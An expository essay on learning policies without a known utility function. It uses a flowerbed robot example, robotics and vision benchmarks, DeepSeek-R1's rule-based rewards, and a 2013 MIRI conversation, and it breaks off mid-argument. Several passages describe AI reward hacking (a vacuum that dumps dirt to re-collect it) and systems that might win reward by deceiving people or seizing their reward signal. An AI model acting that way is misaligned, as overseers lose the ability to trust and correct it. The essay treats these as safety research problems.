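# Learning Policies When the Utility Function Is Unknown

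## Policies, utility functions and the ways a utility function can be unknown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that grades the result, and adjusts to earn higher grades. This works as long as somebody can provide the number. In backgammon, the grade can be based on the rules of the game, but there are no such rules for what a household robot does in a particular family's garden. Its designers have to infer what the family wants from what its members do, choose and say.

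The problem is to learn a policy without knowing the utility function. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and the relevant one here is the one that reflects what the people concerned actually want.

Much of the interest in the problem comes from people who worry about very capable machines. The term "friendly AI" goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which uses it for AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit humans without harming them. The term describes a system's behaviour and leaves its internal design open. Some researchers argue that such behaviour requires solving the unknown-utility problem, partly because it may not be practical to write out human preferences across broad domains, as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark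 say in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

### Policies, returns and regret

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

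A policy, written π, picks an action in each state. Running it produces a stream of rewards. The return is the sum of that stream, with each reward shrunk by another factor of γ for every step of delay. Chance plays a part, so the sensible comparison between policies is their expected return:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward function, and E is the average over everything chance might do while π is running. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return:

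π* = arg max over π of V(π)

Murphy (2024) illustrates discounting in the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a policy that takes longer to reach the reward scores slightly worse.

Regret is the shortfall from the best policy:

Regret(π) = V(π*) − V(π)

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes regret as the expected reward an agent forfeits by not following the best informed policy. That policy is chosen with full knowledge of the problem, so a learner that starts out ignorant will usually incur some regret while it learns.

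Designers train the system to maximise R, but nothing in these formulas guarantees that R matches the utility function. Russell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward for the dirt it picks up and can also empty its container. The best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt and pick it up again indefinitely, but the owner wanted a clean floor. So a designer who has written down a reward function may still not know the utility function. When the two functions match, regret in reward is the same as regret in utility, but otherwise the regret that people care about is the loss of utility.

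### A robot and a flowerbed

Suppose a robot carries things from a shed to a house. The trip takes 6 minutes across a flowerbed or 10 minutes by a path. The owner dislikes waiting and trampled flowers, so the penalty for a trip is its length in minutes plus c for each crossing, where c is unknown to the robot. If c = 2, the owner would wait up to two extra minutes to spare the bed one crossing.

Crossing costs 6 + c and the path costs 10. Utility is the negative of cost, so crossing is better when c < 4, the path is better when c > 4, and the two tie at c = 4.

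The regret of taking the wrong route is |c − 4|. With c = 1, crossing costs 7 and going round costs 10, so a robot that goes round has a regret of 3. With c = 9, crossing costs 15, so a robot that crosses has a regret of 5.

Leaving c out of the program has the same effect as setting it to 0. The robot then minimises only minutes, so it goes through the flowers every time.

The robot might also not know ordinary facts, such as how long the path takes today. This is a different kind of ignorance, which it can resolve by using a clock. The standard model for hidden facts about the world is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) contrasts this with a newer model in which the agent may be able to see the state but cannot see the reward.

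### Known formulas and scored trials

People use "unknown utility function" for at least four situations, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- (a) Someone has the formula. The owner tells the robot that c = 9.
- (b) The robot lacks the formula, but a correct score arrives after each trial. The robot crosses, and a display shows a cost of 15.
- (c) No score arrives, only indirect evidence. The robot sees the owner walk round the bed.
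- (d) There may be no determinate function to find. The owner has never weighed tulips against minutes, and no value of c is the true one.

When designers have the formula, the remaining work is computation. Murphy notes that if they also know the transition probabilities, and the states are few enough to list, dynamic programming will find the optimal policy. This technique computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, and it requires no learning. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) makes the point in terms of regret, noting that for any single decision process, an algorithm that outputs the optimal policy for that process has zero regret.

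The computation can still be enormous. Stuart Russell gives the example of backgammon in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The reward function takes only a line or two to write down, since the reward is zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192. But the value of a position midway through the game depends on every dice roll still to come.

Ordinary reinforcement learning covers the case where the robot sees its score on a display but doesn't have the formula. The learner keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and moves the estimate towards each score it receives. It has to explore, because it learns nothing about actions it never tries. A common rule is to take a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. In the garden, one crossing is enough. The display shows 15 after a 6-minute trip, so c =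 9. The robot incurs a regret of 5 once and takes the path from then on. If the display is noisy, the robot can average the readings from a few crossings.

Some problems can't be learned even with scores. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a trap. In one of two possible worlds, the first move is a mistake that the agent can never undo, while in the other the same move is right. Whatever the agent does, its regret keeps growing in one of the two worlds. Similarly, if the flowers were the last of their species, a very low score after the first crossing would be accurate but would come too late to save them.

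Even so, the formula and the display are both examples of the "known-utility case", which means that the designers can compute or measure the score of any outcome the learner reaches in training. If an estimate of c is wrong, the score contradicts it as soon as the robot crosses.

### When the scores stop

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that cannot always see their rewards. A monitor sits between the agent and the reward, and shows either the true reward or a blank. In the paper's example, a human supervisor hands out the rewards and then leaves the room. The task has not changed, since the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the agent no longer sees them.

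Unobserved rewards are different from rare ones. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) points out that an agent in a sparse-reward task sees every reward, even though most are zero. When a reward is unobserved, the agent doesn't learn whether it was zero or something else.

If the agent can find a way to observe every reward, for instance by first pressing a button that switches the monitor on, it can in principle still learn the optimal policy. If the agent can never observe even one of the rewards, Kazemipour and colleagues call the problem unsolvable, because no method can guarantee finding the optimal policy. They give the example of an agent that can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but can never observe the reward for going left. Their algorithm tries hard to observe rewards, then assumes the worst about any that stay hidden,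 so the agent goes to the gold. They prove a bound on how many steps the algorithm needs to get close to the best worst-case policy.

Assuming the worst is a reasonable way to handle an unknown value, but it can make the robot too cautious. Suppose the robot has no display and knows only that c lies between 0 and 20. If it assumes the worst, it will always take the path, even when c is 1 and the owner would happily have lost a few petals.

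### Indirect evidence

However, the owner is usually around, and she gives evidence of what she wants when she walks through her garden, chooses between options, or complains. The hard problem in this subject is situation (c), the unknown-utility case proper, where there is plenty of such evidence but no scores.

The usual formal model is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in a shared environment and have the same reward function, which contains a parameter θ. Russell describes a version in which only the human knows the reward function, but the robot's payoff still equals the human's reward. In the garden example, θ is c.

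In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot holds a belief about θ and updates it after each human action. The update depends on both the action and the human's entire policy, because the policy determines how likely that action was under each possible θ.

This dependence separates indirect evidence from a score. When the owner walks round the bed, c is at least 4 if she always takes the route that is best for her, but her walk carries no information about c if she goes round out of habit. The robot sees the same walk either way, so what it can conclude depends on a human model, an assumed link between what people want and what they do. The robot needed no such assumption to use the display that read 15. A thumbs-up after a trip looks like a score, but it is also behaviour to interpret, at least when the owner could not see the flowerbed from where she stood. Inverse reinforcement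 learning, the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour, is the best-known attempt to interpret such behaviour.

Sometimes the human is still learning her own utility function, as when an owner who has just moved in finds out how much she minds trampled tulips by seeing it happen. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The person sees the payoffs, but the robot sees only which option the person picks. The paper shows that a person who does better alone does not necessarily do better with the robot's help, because the robot benefits from choices that reveal the payoffs.

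The flowerbed problem is simpler than real problems in one respect, because somebody has already told the robot that crossings are what matter, and only one number is missing. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work on assistance games mostly dealt with about ten or fewer discrete reward parameters, and it uses an environment with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether size is the real obstacle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), where Yudkowsky works, summarised a conversation in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt saw no big difference between learning a utility function from a parameterised family and learning an arbitrary one. Yudkowsky replied that it would be extremely hard to parameterise the family so that it included human ideas of the right thing to do, unless it could express any computation.

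The garden example gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry. If the owner minds crossings only while the bees are feeding, then no value of c is correct, and more data will only help find the least bad one. A space of 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities helps only if some of them take the bees into account. Flexible families may still work, but the number of possibilities is a poor measure of whether the right one is among them.

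### When there may be nothing determinate to find

All of this supposes that c exists. The conditions for that are quite precise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set them out while examining a claim by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They start from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Someone's preferences over gambles fit a utility function, in the sense that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected utility, if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

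- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

The resulting function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

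To turn a utility function into step-by-step rewards, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. It says that putting the same experience before two different futures may change the strength of preference between them only by a fixed factor specific to that experience. This factor acts as the discount. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, likewise find that the familiar sum of rewards requires a constraint on preferences beyond the four axioms.

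Of the four, completeness seems to describe people least well. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally happy with an apple or a banana from having no preference at all, and mention justice and mercy as values that may not be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that rule out incomparable and incommensurable values. If an owner cannot rank "four minutes sooner" against "flowers intact", no value of c represents their preferences.

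Two owners can produce the same result even if each has a definite value of c. If one has c = 1 and the other c = 9, the average is 5 and the robot should take the path. But someone had to decide to weight the owners' wishes equally, and no amount of observation would have revealed that weighting.

An inference procedure will return a value for c even if the owner has no exchange rate between flowers and minutes. If an owner's walks over a month go half through the bed and half round it, the procedure may well report c = 4 with some random variation. An owner who has no exchange rate and chooses her route arbitrarily would leave the same record. Making the path a minute longer ought to tell the two owners apart, since someone whose c really is 4 should then always cross the bed. But this test would be reliable only if people never made mistakes about which way to walk.

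## Learning with a known utility function in robotics and computer vision

The garden robot struggled because nobody could score its performance. Computer vision and robotics are the usual examples of fields without this problem, since a program can count a classifier's mistakes and a sensor can measure how fast a robot walks. Both fields show how much a learner gains from a computable score. However, they rely on human judgement more than the contrast with the garden robot suggests, and the clearest examples of computable scores now come from mathematics and programming.

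### Image classifiers

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each possible label. To train one, researchers collect pictures, pay people to label them, and hold some back for testing. Suppose a training picture has the label "cat", and the classifier gives cat 0.2, dog 0.5 and fox 0.3. Training on that picture takes three steps:

1. The program computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right label, here −ln 0.2 = 1.61. A classifier that gave cat a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.
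2. The program computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each adjustable number in the network changes. At the network's output, the gradient for this loss is the probability minus 1 for the right label, and simply the probability for the others: −0.8 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for fox.
3. The program moves every adjustable number a small step against the gradient, which raises the output for cat and lowers the outputs for dog and fox.

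People who use the classifier care about how often it is wrong, but designers can't train on the error rate directly. A tiny change to the network usually doesn't change any of its answers, so the gradient of the error rate is zero almost everywhere. Designers therefore train on the logarithmic loss and measure the error rate afterwards. Even here, the learner minimises a different number from the one people want, but this does little harm because anyone can check the error rate on the held-out pictures.

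The held-out pictures also provide a statistical guarantee. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for picture x, and y the label:

error on the source = probability that f(x) ≠ y

error on the test set = (number of test pictures with f(x) ≠ y) / n

If the n test pictures are a random draw from the source and nobody used them to build the classifier, the standard deviation of the test error is at most 0.5/√n. With 10,000 pictures that is half a percentage point, so the test error will be within about one point of the classifier's error rate on the whole source 95% of the time.

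Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how well this works in practice. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled pictures, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them the original labelling instructions. Then they ran classifiers published over a decade on 10,000 of the new pictures.

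Every classifier did worse. On ImageNet, the best one fell from 83% correct to 72%, and the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44%. With 10,000 pictures, chance can't explain a drop of 11 points. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5%.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell on the new ImageNet test because its pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly. Researchers had also tuned their designs against the old test pictures for years, which breaks the condition that nobody used them to build the classifier. But if that had caused the drop, newer classifiers should have gained little on the new pictures, and instead each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one.

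The guarantee failed because the source had changed, even though the team had worked hard to keep it the same. The ranking of the classifiers hardly moved, so the old test was still a good way to decide which of two designs was better.

The experiment also shows how much the score depends on human judgement. "Correct" means agreeing with the people who labelled the pictures, and small differences in which pictures those people accepted shifted accuracy by about ten points. This usually matters little, because people rarely disagree about whether something is a cat, which makes the labellers' opinion very close to a fact.

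Classification is also easier than the garden problem because the training pictures are fixed in advance, so somebody can label all of them before training starts. A policy's actions affect which situations come next, and these can include situations that nobody thought to label.

### Teaching a robot to walk

Nobody can label the right motor command for each of a robot's joints two hundred times a second. Roboticists write a cost function instead, and the reward is the negative of the cost. *Quadruped Robot Simulation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists typical terms for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. They include the gap between the commanded speed and the actual speed, the squared torque at the joints, the mechanical power, and a fixed charge whenever the body sinks too low. The total is a weighted sum:

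cost = w₁ · (speed error) + w₂ · (torque²) + w₃ · (power) + w₄ · (collisions) + …

A computer can calculate the utility from the robot's state at any moment, and one of the two main ways to use it is trajectory optimisation. A planner uses the equations of motion to search for the path with the highest utility, and a second module makes the robot follow that path. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain that this was hard for walking because the planner had to run while the robot was moving and needed approximations about how feet meet the ground. They add that it still did worse than the best hand-built controllers.

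They instead used reinforcement learning in simulation. They spent under four minutes recording how ANYmal's real motors responded to commands, then trained a small network to predict the resulting torque and added it to the simulator. The policy controlled the simulated robot for up to six seconds at a time. An attempt ended early, with an extra cost, if the body hit the ground or a joint went past its limit. The learning algorithm adjusted the policy to lower its expected discounted cost. Training took about four hours on a desktop computer and covered roughly a quarter of a billion steps, or nine days of simulated walking. The team then copied the policy onto the real robot with no further training.

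To test the policy, they gave the robot a new random command every two seconds for 30 seconds. The policy's average speed error was 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing controller on the same commands, and it used less torque and power. One 30-second run is weak evidence for the exact margin, but the policy also did better in separate tests at four fixed speeds. A second policy reached 1.5 metres per second, beating the robot's previous record of 1.2.

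The computable score made several things possible:

- The number of trials had almost no limit. A policy for getting up after a fall went through 79 days of simulated time in eleven hours, and none of the simulated crashes broke anything.
- The team could compare designs, because they could send the same commands to two controllers and measure both.
- Failures were easy to detect. When Hwangbo and colleagues trained policies with two simpler models of the motors, the real robot fell over before completing a step.
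- There were statistical guarantees for new cases from the same source. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), a humanoid robot fell in 21 of 1,024 simulated runs. That puts its true fall rate between roughly 1% and 3%, at least in that simulator. It gives no such assurance about a wet kitchen floor.

### Choosing the weights

The weights in the cost function are exchange rates, like c in the garden. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) gives a set of them for another four-legged robot: 5 for keeping to the commanded speed, 10 for stepping in the right pattern, −0.0005 for joint torque, and −10 for exceeding a joint's speed limit. These weights are hard to get right. Hwangbo and colleagues report that the robot moves unnaturally if the penalties on torque and joint speed are too low, and learns to stand still if they are too high. They avoided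 this by starting training with those penalties at 30% of their final size and then raising them.

Even so, tuning the cost function for walking took about two days. The policy for getting up took about a week, largely because it was hard to express safety concerns such as violent impacts and fast-swinging legs as costs. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, say that walking policies often need more than ten hand-made reward terms, and that designers tend to keep adjusting them after seeing how the real robot behaves.

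Their own method uses only four terms: keeping to the commanded speed, energy lost in the motors, collisions, and how hard the feet land. They derived the energy term from the physics of the motors and fitted the simulator more closely to the real machine. ANYmal's cost of transport, a standard measure of the energy it takes to move a robot's weight a given distance, was 32% lower than with the best earlier methods. This removes a good deal of guesswork, but someone still has to decide how much energy a smaller speed error is worth.

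In robotics the reward function is usually provisional. The designers watch the robot and change the weights when they dislike something it does. I would still put walking close to the known-utility case, because the designers can tell within minutes whether the finished robot falls, how well it follows commands and how much power it draws, and a bad gait in simulation does no harm.

### Answers that a program can check

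In mathematics and programming, the score can be much closer to what people want. A contest problem has one right answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses fixed rules to check each output in this way.

The best-known example is a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with a model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it on problems with checkable answers. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases, and added a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training algorithm then compared each solution's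 reward r with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1, the others earn 0, and all of them follow the format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model can change at once. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from them.

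Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step, and produced about 5.3 million graded solutions that nobody had to read. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor.

DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models, which are networks trained to predict how good an output is. DeepSeek said such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. It also said that retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. Similarly, the company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based checks wherever possible because they resist manipulation, and uses a learned reward model for tasks such as creative writing.

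The jump in accuracy may not be due entirely to the rewards being correct. *Sailing by the Stars* mentions a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. A good reward function is also most useful to a learner that already succeeds some of the time. DeepSeek points out that its starting model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and could produce plausible solutions for the training to select from.

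R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which the accuracy reward did not penalize. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language when it trained the later model, DeepSeek-R1. This slightly lowered performance on the tasks, but people preferred the result. Users valued readability, but the original reward gave it zero weight, just as the robot that counted only minutes gave zero weight to the flowers.

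DeepSeek-R1 was meant to be a general assistant, so it also needed training on requests with no answer key. For these, DeepSeek used learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, with an earlier DeepSeek model picking the better response in each pair. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that DeepSeek added these rewards only after the model's reasoning was well established. It used them for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

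In training a single model, the company therefore used checkable rewards for thousands of steps but limited its use of learned ones. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that rewarding only the final outcome works for mathematics and code because the answers are checkable, but may not be enough for subjective tasks.

A program or solution can pass its checks without being fully correct. The program may fail on an untested input, and the solution may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Bad reasoning hardly matters in a contest problem where only the number is needed. But software that people will rely on can pass its tests and still be far from working properly.

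### Robots that copy people

Many recent robots that handle objects learn instead with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. An operator steers the robot through the task by remote control, usually 50 or 100 times, and the network learns to produce the same movements from the same images. This is supervised learning again, with the operator's movements as the labels.

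The training score therefore measures how closely the robot copies the operator, not whether the cup ends up on the other cup. A robot that takes a different but equally good route scores badly, while one that matches the operator closely until its grip slips scores well. Apprenticeship learning, which researchers have used for driving and helicopters, tries to infer a reward from such demonstrations, but these robots imitate them.

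People measure task success after training, by testing the finished policy. In *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026), two versions of the π0.5 policy learned from the same 400 demonstrations. Each version then had 20 tries at each of four tasks, and a try counted as a success if the robot finished within 30 seconds without help. The standard version succeeded in 42.5% of its tries, and the version that also learned to predict video succeeded in 61.25%.

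That is 34 successes against 49, out of 80 tries each. If the tries were independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 34 points. On one of the tasks the improvement was 5 points, or one extra success. *GlanceWAM* (2026) used 50 tries per task and found 79.2% for its own policy against 69.6% for π0.5. These experiments are respectable by the field's standards, but DeepSeek's program graded more solutions in one training step than the total number of tries in most such papers.

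This is because each try takes a person's time. *WISE* (2026) describes a typical procedure: the robot and objects are returned to their starting positions before every try, nobody may step in, and partial success counts as failure. *WISE* ran 96 episodes per task in simulation, where the simulator determined success, but only 20 on the real robot. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) took over 20 hours to run about 800 episodes across seven models, and could try each variant of a task only once per model. One imitation policy, ACT, succeeded in 18% of familiar variants and 8% of unfamiliar ones.

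Researchers also have to define success. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a robot succeeds at putting a book on a shelf if the book goes in at least half the depth of the shelf. It succeeds at pressing a button if it presses the right one at least once before time runs out, so under the rule as written, a robot that pressed all four buttons would pass. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) measures separately whether a robot grasps the object it was told to grasp and whether it grasps any object. A robot can be good at picking things up but bad at following instructions, and a single success rate would not show whether it had grasped the wrong object or failed to grasp anything.

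*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) added reinforcement learning after imitation and raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The feedback during reinforcement learning came from a world model, a learned network that predicts what will happen. People still had to run the real robot to find out whether training on these predictions had improved its behaviour.

### How much of the utility function is known

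*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three ways in which a learning system can go wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, may have the right objective (or at least a way to evaluate it) but find it impractical to evaluate often, or may have the right objective but poor training data.

Learned systems can fail for several reasons, but only a wrong objective is a case of not knowing the utility function. Image classifiers mostly suffer from poor data. They made more mistakes on the new ImageNet pictures than on the original ones, even though everyone agreed on what counted as a mistake. For robots that handle objects, the main obstacle is how long each test takes. DeepSeek had the same problem in software engineering, where it blamed slow evaluation for R1's small gains. Walking robots do suffer from wrong objectives, at least in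 early drafts, but their designers find out quickly.

Calling the utility function "known" is most accurate in contest mathematics, because the answer key covers nearly everything anyone wants from an answer. In computer vision, it is accurate when people have already labelled the images and would agree on the labels. In robotics, it is accurate for whether the robot did the task, but much less so for whether the robot did it in a way its owner would like.

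Researchers in a laboratory can mostly ignore that last question because they control what is on the table. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and knocks over a vase in its way. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but a real house contains far more breakable things than anyone could list, and a robot that scored 100% on stacking cups in the laboratory would have learned nothing about them.

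## Why mistaken values do not correct themselves the way mistaken beliefs do

A robot that has learned only to stack cups will notice at once if a cup is heavier than it expected, but it may never learn that breaking a vase was a mistake.

The garden robot can make both kinds of mistake on one trip. Suppose it expects the crossing to take 6 minutes, but rain has turned the ground to mud and the crossing now takes 8. It also gives flowers no weight, although the owner's c is 9. The robot corrects its time estimate after one trip, because it can measure how long the crossing took. It does not correct the weight on flowers, even if it predicts exactly how many stems it will break. Its own cost function puts the trip at 8, which still beats 10 minutes by the path, so it finds nothing to correct. The owner's cost function puts the trip at 17, a regret of 7, and she will incur that regret again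 every time the robot crosses.

The robot can detect a mistaken belief by comparing the belief's predictions with what happens. It cannot detect a mistaken utility function this way, because a utility function only ranks outcomes and makes no predictions that could turn out to be false.

Beliefs don't always correct themselves either. A robot that wrongly thinks the path takes 20 minutes will never walk it, so it will never learn otherwise. But a single walk would correct that belief, while no amount of walking would reveal c. This difference between beliefs and values also disappears in the known-utility case, where the designers have built the robot to treat a displayed score as a correction.

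### Whether reality bites back

Yudkowsky emphasised this asymmetry in the October 2013 conversation in which he and Jacob Steinhardt disagreed about parameterised families of utility functions. Steinhardt was then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who also took part, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, so its wording only approximates what the speakers said.

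Steinhardt asked why values should be more fragile than beliefs. If the designers have written a correct "meta-utility function", a rule for inferring the utility function from evidence, then the system infers its utility function as it infers other things. A fault that spoiled this inference should spoil its other inferences too.

Yudkowsky answered that "reality bites back" against mistaken beliefs but not against mistaken values. If a system thinks that things fall upward, or a cosmic ray flips a bit and makes it revise its beliefs in the wrong direction, it soon fails at everything, and the parts that still work can detect the ones that don't. But if 10% of its utility function changes, the other 90% gives the system no way to recognize the change as a mistake.

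The two answers are more compatible than the exchange suggests. A robot could treat c as an unknown fact about its owner and estimate it from what she does. If a glitch resets its estimate from 9 to 0, it will expect her to cross the bed, see her walk round, and move the estimate back up. This is Steinhardt's case, and the error corrects itself. But if the glitch alters the rule that makes the robot care about the owner's c, no later observation will restore that rule. Yudkowsky agreed that designers could make utilities depend on evidence, but said they would have to code this explicitly, since a system that maximises paperclips doesn't update towards maximising something else. He guessed that getting the meta-utility function right would be 10% of the work on friendly AI, and that the other 90% would be building the rest of the system so that the function kept working as the system improved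 itself.

Amodei and Steinhardt also doubted that a machine could have a badly wrong goal and still function. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy while pleasing them is the only way it can make them smile. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers everything in smiley faces. Amodei thought such a system must have a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had only seen its behaviour.

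Amodei then suggested that many potentially dangerous systems would make mistakes about the world that broke them before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky accepted that safety and competence are correlated. But he said this is only because a system has to work to be safe, and that a system can still work without being safe.

The flowerbed bears Yudkowsky out on the logical point, since a robot with c set to 0 is an excellent carrier of parcels. Amodei's suggestion is about which faults tend to show up first, and no toy example can settle that. (The conversation also covered commercial incentives and the prospects for testing later systems, which matter more to the argument about friendly AI.)

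### A vision module and a learned policy

Amodei asked Yudkowsky whether he would put a hypothetical Google vision system inside a friendly AI. The system would be about as good as the human visual cortex and built with opaque statistical learning. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to use it, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the module made no policy decisions. He was much more nervous about a procedure that mutates policies, runs them in simulation and keeps whichever one worked best the last thousand times.

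This preference follows from the asymmetry between mistaken beliefs and mistaken values. A vision module's output describes what is there, and other parts of the system can check it. If the output shows an open doorway and the robot hits a wall, the error is plain. When designers select a policy for its results, its knowledge of the world is mixed with its aims. Several different aims might have produced the same thousand successes, so the designers can't tell from the successes which aim the policy has.

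Yudkowsky said he would trust a thousand trials to predict the next draw from the same barrel, much as a test set predicts a classifier's errors on pictures from the same source. He worried that a run in the real world is not drawn from the same barrel as a thousand simulated runs. Steinhardt objected that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before wouldn't get far enough to be dangerous, because the world keeps changing and only robust designs cope with that.

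Yudkowsky also said that policy learning was "basically fine" at the power it had in 2013, except for policies that control a system's changes to itself. He said he would worry much more about the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon. Much of the field has since adopted the approach that made him nervous. For example, ANYmal's walking policy and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were both learned through trial and error, guided by a score.

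In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the argument for neural networks in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. When a network predicts wrongly, its loss rises and training corrects the error. But many different goals can agree with the loss function on every training case and disagree elsewhere, and training gives no reason to prefer one over another. He added that a reward signal from people does not solve this problem, because a system can also earn reward by deceiving them or taking control of the signal.

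### Tying values to something observable

Steinhardt said that a learner receives plenty of supervision about concrete things, and that some of this filters up to more abstract concepts, which he called "weakly supervised". He didn't claim that values get feedback of their own. A learner can't work out what to value from information about the world alone, so its values get no supervision unless somebody ties them to something it can get feedback about.

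Human behaviour is the obvious source of evidence about human values. An AI that predicts what people do gets corrected whenever it is wrong, so Steinhardt expected it to form a concept of what people actually want. That concept might be one among a thousand, and nothing would connect it to the AI's actions, but designers could use it.

Yudkowsky thought that accurate prediction would favour a different concept, that of whatever makes people say yes, including flattery, framing and fraud. He gave the example of prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. A machine that only needs to predict or manipulate people will model this quirk in detail. It has no reason to work out what someone's utility function would be without the quirk, which a machine meant to serve that person would need to do first.

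Suppose the garden robot learns to predict when the owner will give a thumbs-up. It corrects its model after every wrong prediction and soon learns that she approves of crossings when she can't see the bed. The robot now predicts her approval very well, but it can't learn from any prediction error whether it should seek her approval or protect the tulips.

### Two worlds that look the same

Towards the end of the conversation, Steinhardt proposed a research question he had heard from a colleague. If an AI has unlimited computing power and is supposed to acquire a utility function it doesn't know, how could it do so?

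The robot cannot determine c through computing power alone. Suppose that c is either 3 or 5. If c = 3, crossing lowers utility by 9 and taking the path lowers it by 10. If c = 5, crossing lowers utility by 11 and taking the path lowers it by 10. The wrong route has a regret of 1 in either case. The owner is away and gives no sign of her wishes, so everything the robot can observe, including the clock and the broken stems, is the same in both cases.

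The robot makes T trips and may use any policy, including a randomized one. Let N be the number of trips on which it crosses the bed.

1. The robot chooses its first route before it has seen anything, so the chance that it crosses is the same in both worlds.
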